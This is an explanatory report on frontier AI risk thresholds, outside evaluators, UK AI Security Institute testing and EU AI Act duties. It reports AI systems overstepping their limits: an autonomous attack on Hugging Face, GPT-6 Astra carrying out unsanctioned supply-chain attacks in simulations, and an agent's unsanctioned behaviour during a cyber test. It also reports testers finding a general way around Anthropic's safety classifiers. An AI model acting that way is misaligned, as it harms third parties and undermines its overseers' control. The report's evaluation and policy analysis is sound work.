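Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They do this once for a world without AI and once for a world in which attackers have the model. The difference is the harm that AI adds, which they sum over all types of attack. They then multiply the total by a number that depends on how the company releases the model. Public access through an API, the interface that lets customers' software use a model, counts as 1. Vetted access or internal use counts as less than 1. Open weights can count as more than 1, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

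The cyber example starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year. The paper divides that sum among ten types of attack, by attackers ranging from low-skilled criminals to states. It then assumes a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The model increases the number of attacks and, for all but the two most sophisticated classes of attacker, the chance that each one succeeds. The harm from each successful attack stays the same.

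With public access, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year, about $49.65 billion from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware and $18.25 billion from more skilled attackers. The paper compares this with $1 billion, a figure from the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. To keep the harm to $1 billion, a restricted release would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. A vetting scheme that stopped 95% of the harm would still leave about $3.4 billion.

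The result depends heavily on the inputs. The first two alternatives below use the ends of the 90% confidence interval for the cost of cybercrime. The last two assume that defenders' own use of AI cancels some of the added harm from common crimes, an effect the main calculation leaves out. The last column is $1 billion divided by each total.

| Assumption | Added harm per year with public access | Access that keeps harm at $1 billion |
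|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |
| AI defence cancels half the added common crime | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
| AI defence cancels all the added common crime | $18.25 billion | 5.5% |

These are the paper's own illustrative estimates, not measurements. Its authors chose the figures for each type of attack so that the total would match $500 billion, and they cite no source for the multipliers for different kinds of release. They stand by one conclusion, that public access to such a model exceeds the $1 billion mark across the whole range of cybercrime estimates. Internal use falls clearly below it. Vetted access could fall on either side, depending on the inputs.

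Even the firm conclusion depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to damage from a single incident, but the paper compares it with annual worldwide losses from cybercrime, which come mostly from small crimes. If those losses are $500 billion a year, a model would reach the threshold by increasing them by 0.2%, which many ordinary tools might do. The authors acknowledge the mismatch and do not base their proposed TLO rule on the dollar figures.

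The method is more useful for showing what a company would have to prove. If the company says vetting makes a powerful model safe to offer, an auditor can ask how often the vetting admits people it should reject, how often users get past the filters, and how easily thieves could take over an approved account or steal the weights. These can be measured, though much of the data may not be public.

### Why biology gets no number

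The same formula applies to biological weapons, but there are no data for any of its three terms. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has measured the chance of completing one, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities, and careful methods can improve their estimates, but there is no record of past attacks to check them against. By contrast, a bad estimate about cybercrime will eventually conflict with breach reports and insurance claims.

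The structure of a biological attack also makes it harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. An attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, perhaps enhance it, prepare it for use, release it and avoid detection. If every stage is necessary, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model raises the chance of good planning from 50% to 100% while the chance of preparing the agent stays at 1%. The overall chance doubles but remains below 1%. Existing tests mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge, where models already do very well. They provide little evidence about preparation and release, where the main barriers are physical skill and equipment.

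That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who cannot synthesise an agent may find another way to obtain it. Treating each stage as a single obstacle can therefore understate the risk. AI systems that design proteins or run laboratory equipment may also weaken the physical barriers.

Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the evidence that a biological threshold would need, without setting one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at the hardest stages, and a simulation would combine their estimates and the uncertainty in them. The threshold would be crossed if, for example, the overall chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated scenarios. Experts have not yet produced these estimates.

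### Who can check a company's judgement?

Outside testers have worked under contract with AI companies for years, and OpenAI describes their work as a protection against "self-confirmation". But they often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while staff are using it inside the company. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot learn from the model. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points to an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, where the problem arose well before outsiders would normally have tested the model.

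Outside evaluators gained wider access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

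On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

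Two METR reports published three weeks later show how much that power can matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In its public report, the company described the speed-up in its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and an acknowledgement that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. With estimates this close to the threshold, a small difference in method could decide whether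 Anthropic's promises to delay apply.

Readers cannot determine for themselves whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could still give its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The public therefore has a second opinion from people who saw the evidence and a rough description of that evidence.

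A common threshold based on public data would avoid this problem but might be much less sensitive. For automated research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of progress at five times the normal trend for at least three months, measured from benchmark scores. All three leading companies' texts could accommodate this threshold, but a company whose rate of progress had only doubled would fall far short of it.

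OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

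Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms for outside access. For six weeks from early December, the nonprofit's staff can study a handful of models, selected internal tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

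In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but finds that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise.

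*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies, there are too few of them, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. METR acknowledges the social ties, but its November reports are some evidence that it can still publicly contradict Anthropic on an important point. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a disagreement but cannot stop a release.

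### What a regulator can check

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to include embedded evaluators as well as testing and auditing. A legal right of access would stop a company from ending the arrangement when it became inconvenient, but it would not make a vague threshold precise. A rule tied to a threshold can be checked only as well as the underlying test allows, and evaluators with full access to Anthropic's evidence on automated research still had a range of plausible answers.

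A cyber rule could be fairly precise. A regulator could specify the simulated network, the number of attempts, the token budget and the harness, then have someone independent run the test. The regulator would need the power to replace the test, since models may soon complete any fixed network every time. If the rule allowed restricted releases, the regulator would also need to be able to demand companies' data on vetting and filters. Anterola and colleagues found no body with such powers over a threshold shared by all companies. SB 53, for instance, penalises a developer for departing from its own framework.

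For biological weapons, a regulator can require a company to run uplift trials, publish its methods and explain its conclusion. It can punish a company that skips a step or lies about a result. But if the company follows every step and concludes that its model is below the threshold, the regulator has no accepted test to prove it wrong.

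## How did the frameworks enter British policy, and what does the UK AI Security Institute do with them?

British ministers took up the idea of capability thresholds within weeks of the first company framework, describing it in a government paper in October 2023. In May 2024 they announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish their own frameworks. None of these documents is legally binding. UK AISI tests many of the most capable models, some before release, but companies choose whether to give it access, and it cannot stop a launch. By late 2026 the government was asking Parliament for powers to inspect and test AI companies.

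### From company policies to a government paper

In September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its policy, Britain's Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas before the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Companies published their answers on 27 October. The government issued a companion paper the same day, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), to help readers judge the answers.

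The first of the nine areas was "responsible capability scaling". Its name and content resemble those of the responsible scaling policies that Anthropic and ARC Evals had described a month earlier. In the government's version, a company assesses a model's risks before developing or deploying it, sets thresholds in advance, and commits to specific safeguards at each one. It fits those safeguards to the stage of deployment and prepares to pause if they are not ready. It also shares its risk assessments with governments and other companies, makes named people accountable, and lets outsiders verify that it follows the policy. The government's list has a counterpart to each of the five questions that ARC Evals wanted such a policy to answer.

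Ministers did not present capability scaling as their own idea, describing it in the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* as "something several are already putting into action".

Beyond what they borrowed, officials wanted companies to tie each threshold to specific observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached it. Few thresholds in today's frameworks would meet that standard, as the uncertainty over Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons and automated research shows. The officials conceded that the science of testing was too new for such observations to catch every risk reliably, and suggested that companies set lower buffer thresholds to avoid overshooting the important ones.

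They also gave governments a much larger role. A company would consult officials and other outsiders when setting its thresholds. Before training a model, it would describe the planned run to the authorities and justify the risk. It would notify them when a model reached a threshold, and again before deployment, once it had put safeguards in place and assessed the remaining risk.

The government's version was weaker on pausing than the company policy it resembled. Anthropic had committed to pausing training or delaying a release if its safeguards were inadequate. The government suggested that companies "make preparations to pause", for example by warning customers that they might lose access and planning how to limit the disruption. This advice is sensible, because a company without such plans will find it much harder to stop, but a company could follow it completely without ever promising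 to stop.

The government also changed what the thresholds measured. Anthropic had defined its levels mostly by what a model can do. The government defined a "risk threshold" by the outcome to avoid, such as a significant rise in cyberattacks or fraud, and then linked that outcome to dangerous abilities. This definition mixed two kinds of threshold that Koessler and colleagues later separated. It also covered ordinary crime, which causes harm on a far smaller scale than Anthropic's policy addressed.

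Companies did not have to follow the paper. The government called it a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". Ministers wanted companies' policies to be public and comparable, but left each company to decide what its policy would contain.

The summits probably led some companies to publish frameworks sooner. OpenAI published its first framework less than seven weeks after Bletchley, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the announcement in Seoul. The timing does not prove that either company would otherwise have waited, but a company about to promise a framework in public had an obvious reason to have one ready.

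### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments, which hosted the next summit, published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government had added more names by February 2025. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the following summit, in France. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, including ten of the original sixteen.

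Under the commitments, a company's framework should set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company should explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and say how it will keep risks below them. It should also check how close its models are to the thresholds. It may continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. "In the extreme", it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold.

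| | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | UK government paper, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A safety level, defined mainly by dangerous abilities | A risk threshold, defined by an unacceptable outcome and linked to dangerous abilities | A threshold of intolerable risk, which the company may define by ability, risk, safeguards or context |
| What the company does | Applies the safeguards for that level | Applies safeguards chosen in advance, then reassesses the risk | Keeps the remaining risk below the threshold |
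| If safeguards fall short | Pauses training or delays release | Prepares to pause development or cut access | Does not develop or deploy the model |
| Status | Company policy | List of options | Voluntary commitment |

The Seoul commitments restored the promise to stop that the 2023 paper had weakened. The closest precedent for the wording is OpenAI's first framework, under which the company would release or further develop a model only if its risk score after safeguards was low enough. An early edition of METR's comparison set the Seoul text beside the companies' own documents and found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published detailed commitments with these elements. Signing added little to what those three had already written down, so the promise was more significant for the other thirteen signatories.

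The negotiated text lost some of the detail in the 2023 paper. The standard that different observers should reach the same answer became a passing remark that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies no longer had to tell the authorities each time a model reached a threshold. They would seek advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments, and share confidential details with them, in each case "as appropriate".

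The commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, and none of the sixteen original signatories has its headquarters in the UK. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the signatory was Google. So although Britain brought the companies together and helped to write the commitments, they give it no special claim to see a company's tests or models. The commitments also mention independent evaluators and other bodies that home governments consider suitable. A British institute could be among them, but the commitments do not guarantee this.

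The commitments are "voluntary", with no penalty for breaking them and no body to decide whether a company has done so. Each company chooses its own threshold, measures its own model against it and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. It may also change its approach later, provided it explains the change in public. A company that set its threshold very high could keep every promise and never delay a model. The commitments did, however, create a public standard that critics could cite against a signatory.

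The UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that 27 countries would develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. These thresholds might have narrowed companies' choices by preventing them from classifying models with the same ability differently. But in 2026, Anterola and colleagues found no body with powers over a threshold common to all companies.

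### What UK AISI is

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, the day before the companies published their policies. After the summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that it would build the public sector's ability to test AI systems and study their safety. The government could then judge for itself whether a model was dangerous, which it could not do from company documents alone. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, to emphasise threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime over bias and free speech.

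The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. In its first two years or so, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The companies' thresholds mainly cover these areas, so the institute's results are often directly relevant to whether a model has crossed one. But the institute is a research organisation, not a regulator. It does not approve companies' frameworks, and companies do not need its permission to release a model.

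The AI Security Institute also tests for behaviour that no capability threshold describes well. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. OpenAI's cyber threshold covers what a model is able to do, not what it does without permission. Even a company that had correctly classified a model as Critical could therefore learn more from such a test about the safeguards it needs when its own staff use the model.

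Some of the institute's work helps explain why models can cross thresholds unexpectedly. In the spring of 2026 it tested GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones (TLO), one of its own simulated networks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a company cannot stay below a cyber threshold just by not training its models to hack.

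### How a pre-release test works

The institute has no legal right to access a model, so it can test one before release only if the company agrees. The company also decides which version to provide, when and for how long.

The 2023 government paper described what outside testers would ideally receive. They need enough time, with more for riskier or more complex models. They need a version without safety measures, because a thief or a successful jailbreaker would get past those measures. They also need to be able to train the model further, compare it with related models, and examine the other parts of the finished product, such as its filters. The paper warned against letting testers download a model onto their own machines unless security was good enough, because each extra copy makes theft more likely.

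This list separates two kinds of test that are easy to confuse. Testers should remove a model's safeguards when checking whether it has crossed a capability threshold, because refusals would hide what it can do. They should restore the safeguards and try to defeat them when checking whether the model is safe enough to release. A framework needs both results, and a good result on one test is weak evidence for a good result on the other.

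The clearest cases of the institute's findings changing a product come from safeguard tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic both described in September 2025. OpenAI gave the institute early versions of its protections against biological misuse, along with models that would not refuse requests. The institute reported weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed some of them by changing its systems or retraining its filters. Anthropic let British and American government testers attack its classifiers, and redesigned part of that protection after the testers found a general way around it. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which had an interest in showing that the partnership worked. Even so, the fixes that companies make after private reports are probably the institute's most direct effect on models, and outsiders may never hear about most of them.

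The company sees such findings in time to act on them, but the public usually learns less and later. The institute publishes some results as articles and technical reports, and may do so after the model is on sale. The company's leaders still decide whether to release the model.

Testing dangerous models without safeguards also creates risks for the tester. The institute has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own routine cyber tests. On 1 October 2026 it described recent security improvements to its testing systems and the work that remained.

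### The hardest simulated network

The AI Security Institute's most prominent result on a company threshold is in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, dated 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into by planning an attack, linking many steps and recovering from mistakes.

The need for a harder range arose quickly. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete TLO, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues give six completions in ten, presumably from a different set of runs. TLO represents a small, weakly defended network, and its designers built in a route by which an attacker could succeed.

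Zero Energy represents the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The work took five months. The designers followed many standard defensive practices and planted no attack route, so a model had to find a weakness they did not know they had left.

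The institute tested three OpenAI models. The results below combine figures from Constantin's article and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines repeated that figure, but it is far from typical. The institute acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or better prompts.

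Chance cannot explain twelve successes in twelve attempts. Even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval puts the true success rate at about 74%, though this applies only to this network under these conditions. Because both Astra models succeeded every time, the test range could not distinguish them by success rate even in its first use. Only the time and cost show that the newer model is better.

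The models succeeded by doing what the institute described as "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its ranges before.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The models had no cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice and respond to an intruder, so the institute could not tell whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or done real damage. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers had intended. They had no login credentials but started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the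 network. The institute plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in its next version.

Other conditions could have helped or hindered the models. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. Internet access would probably have helped them, but they had none. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what these models can do.

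### In what sense this supports OpenAI's rating

A model meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The institute's result supports the second criterion, because the models received a goal, found a route that nobody had planted, and carried out the attack from beginning to end.

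Breaking into Zero Energy, a single simulated company, does not establish the first ability, which is to defeat many real critical systems, but either ability is enough for a Critical rating. The main doubt about the second is whether the target was hardened in OpenAI's sense, since it had no human defenders and the model got an accidental head start. A strict reader might want to see the same result from outside the network before accepting it as proof. But the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre had designed the network to be difficult, and the institute expected it to last much longer. Together with OpenAI's own tests of Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, the result makes the Critical rating hard to dispute.

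It did not determine whether OpenAI released either model. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, three months before the institute published. The institute had an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model, already rated Critical, on about 17 November. OpenAI could have seen the results before the launch, but they were not yet public.

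Thesis9 reports that OpenAI says it then launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. The test may have influenced the safeguards, but the order of events doesn't show that it did. OpenAI's own framework already required it to protect a Critical model, and it might have made the same changes without the institute.

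The test also could not have shown whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, because the institute ran it with them off. That was the open question, since OpenAI had already accepted that the model was dangerous. The finding confirms only that strong protections were necessary.

An outside check is most valuable when a company has concluded that its model is below a threshold, because that conclusion saves the company money and time. Confirming a rating that goes against the company's commercial interest is less revealing but still useful, because it shows that a government body can reproduce a threshold judgement in cybersecurity. The institute expects to run the same test on other developers' models. Until it does, nobody can use Zero Energy to compare OpenAI's ratings with those of its competitors.

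### Where British legislation stands

Britain had no dedicated statute on frontier models in late 2026, though ministers had started to act. In early October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how strict the rules should be and which risks they should address.

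On 12 October the government announced protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke on the same theme at Imperial College London. Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) summarised the plans as adjustments to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

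The most important legal proposal came a few days later. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. Smith is wary of the clause in this opinion piece, and "broad discretion" is partly a criticism. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, Britain will have a legal right to the kind of access that UK AISI now receives by agreement.

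The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which includes Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report lists ten remaining gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. Eight of them correspond to practices that the government had suggested to companies in 2023.

| Gap listed in 2026 | Suggestion to companies in 2023 |
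|---|---|
| Definition of harms and acceptable risks | Set risk thresholds in advance |
| Statutory powers for access to models | Let outside evaluators test models, especially before release |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Let outsiders check that the company follows its policy |
| Controls on training and internal use | Apply safeguards before internal use where the risk requires it |
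| Safety evidence before release | Tell governments about safeguards and remaining risk before deployment |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Report incidents and near-misses to governments |
| Power to stop | Prepare to pause |
| Stronger safeguards for irreversible release | Consider the risks of publishing a model's weights |

The other two gaps concern liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers.

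The overlap shows how little of the 2023 list had become law in three years. Some companies adopted many of its suggestions, but a company that stops following the overlapping ones breaks no British law. The biggest change from the earlier text is the power to stop. In 2023 the government suggested that companies prepare to stop of their own accord, while the committee's heading raises the possibility that somebody else could make them stop. The committee's report does not bind ministers, who normally have two months to respond to a select committee.

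### Should access rest on law or on agreement?

UK AISI depends on companies' cooperation at a time when demands for regulation are growing. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, calls this "a delicate path". Whether a tester relies on a company's goodwill or has legal powers matters for the thresholds, because it would probably affect what the tester learns.

The first argument for legal powers is that companies control the tests. The institute examined GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, about a week before the launch. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, so only two typical runs of that model would fit into four days if the institute ran them one after another. It can run several copies at once, but harder networks will take longer, and the institute has little time to investigate a surprising result. A legal right to test models could set a minimum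 testing period and cover models that a company uses only internally, the gap that Apollo Research had pointed out.

A company loses little by volunteering for the institute's tests if it expects a good result or has already announced a bad one. A company that is close to a threshold and wants to say it is below it has the most reason to delay or refuse, and its judgement most needs checking. The cooperation of careful companies is therefore weak evidence that voluntary testing would work for a careless one.

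The argument for voluntary agreement is that companies share more with a partner than with an authority that could punish them. Testers learn most from material that no company would publish, such as a model without safeguards, unfinished filters, or details of how a protection works. If that information could lead to a fine or a blocked launch, lawyers would examine every request, and companies might provide only what the law required. The 2025 fixes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards came from this kind of early, informal access.

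Cooperation is even more valuable to Britain because the leading American companies develop their models mostly outside its jurisdiction. A British law could affect what they sell in the UK and what their British offices do, but they might respond by launching later or offering less there. As an attractive technical partner, the institute can see models that the government could not easily seize or inspect. A research body can also change its tests quickly. Zero Energy, a test that took five months to build, stopped being difficult the first time it was used. A regulator that had written it into a formal rule would already need to replace it.

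These arguments are stronger against making the institute a regulator than against giving it a right of access. Other fields separate the two roles. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to obtain evidence but does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. Parliament could similarly let UK AISI demand access to a model and leave penalties to another body. This would reduce the loss of candour but not remove it, because companies would still worry about what the testers passed on. Parliament would therefore have to specify which findings the regulator could see.

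A power to block releases is harder to justify on the present evidence, at least if it covers every kind of risk. Officials could base a decision about cybersecurity risk on a repeatable test, but if they blocked a release over biological risk, the company could reasonably argue that they had merely replaced its judgement with their own. Officials could still require the company to keep its safeguards in place until it had shown that the safeguards were unnecessary, which is how Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their lower biological thresholds.

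## How does the EU AI Act turn company frameworks into legal duties?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. One accepted way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice, under which developers write a safety framework with capability thresholds, follow it and report the results to the AI Office. Companies still choose the thresholds, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand the evidence behind those choices, test models, fine companies and, in extreme cases, order a model off the European market. By early December the Commission had sent formal requests for information, but no order to delay, restrict or withdraw a model was publicly known.

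### From a compute threshold to a framework

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model presents a "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure capabilities before a model exists, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations meets this test. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it, so this duty can arise during training.

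Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. The article does not mention frameworks or capability thresholds, so a company could not tell from the article alone whether it had to set a threshold in advance or what to do if a model crossed one.

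The Code of Practice supplies that detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part in full, with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The Commission appointed them about nine months before it published the final text on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission (2025), developers of models with systemic risk can rely on this chapter to comply with their obligations. A company that breaks the Code loses its agreed way of showing that it meets Article 55, although breaking the Code is not in itself an offence.

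Earlier drafts of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI were more prescriptive. According to a LexisNexis drafting history, the third draft, from March 2025, dropped key performance indicators and asked companies to define their own criteria for when a risk becomes acceptable. Leaving the thresholds to companies was therefore deliberate.

The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the compute threshold might soon cover far more companies, because by some estimates hundreds of models would cross it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, let companies contest the presumption quickly, or consider other measures, including capabilities. Otherwise a small regulator would have to spend its time on models well behind the frontier.

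### Who signed

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

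Refusing to sign the Code does not exempt Meta from Article 55. It has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, and the Code is the obvious standard of comparison. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, likewise concludes from the questions the office sent out in August 2026 that it expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

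The Act also gives models already on the market before 2 August 2025 more time to comply, until 2 August 2027, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

### Writing the framework

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework. Much of it resembles the companies' existing policies. It includes the tiers that trigger action, the safeguards planned for each tier, who is responsible for what, and how the framework can be changed.

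Two other items are more demanding. The company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. It also has to describe whether and how governments or other outsiders can influence its decision to proceed with a model. A company could answer that they have no influence, but it would have to say so in writing.

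The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before launching the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The office should therefore have the framework at least about a week before launch, but it does not have to approve it.

Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if something seriously undermines them, such as an incident suggesting that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. The review must cover any times the company did not follow its own rules. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. Anthropic could still revise its policy as often as it did in 2026, but it would have to explain to the AI Office any changes that affected its European framework.

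### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Company frameworks differ in which risks they cover, but the Code names four that every signatory has to assess. The table compares these four with the risks in the three companies' own frameworks.

| Risk named in the Code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Threshold for weapons of mass destruction |
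| Large-scale cyberattacks | No threshold | Two thresholds | Threshold |
| Loss of human control over a model | Thresholds for automated research and misaligned AI | Thresholds for AI self-improvement | Thresholds for automated research |
| Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers | No threshold | Removed in 2025 | Threshold |

All three companies signed the Code. Anthropic therefore needs measurable tiers for cyberattacks and manipulation in its EU compliance documents, and OpenAI needs them for manipulation. A company can put these tiers in a separate document, so its best-known framework may no longer contain all the thresholds it has to apply.

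Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from a broad list that includes risks to public health, privacy and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power. A risk on the list counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. This excludes many ordinary harms, but the search is still much broader than Anthropic's original focus on catastrophes.

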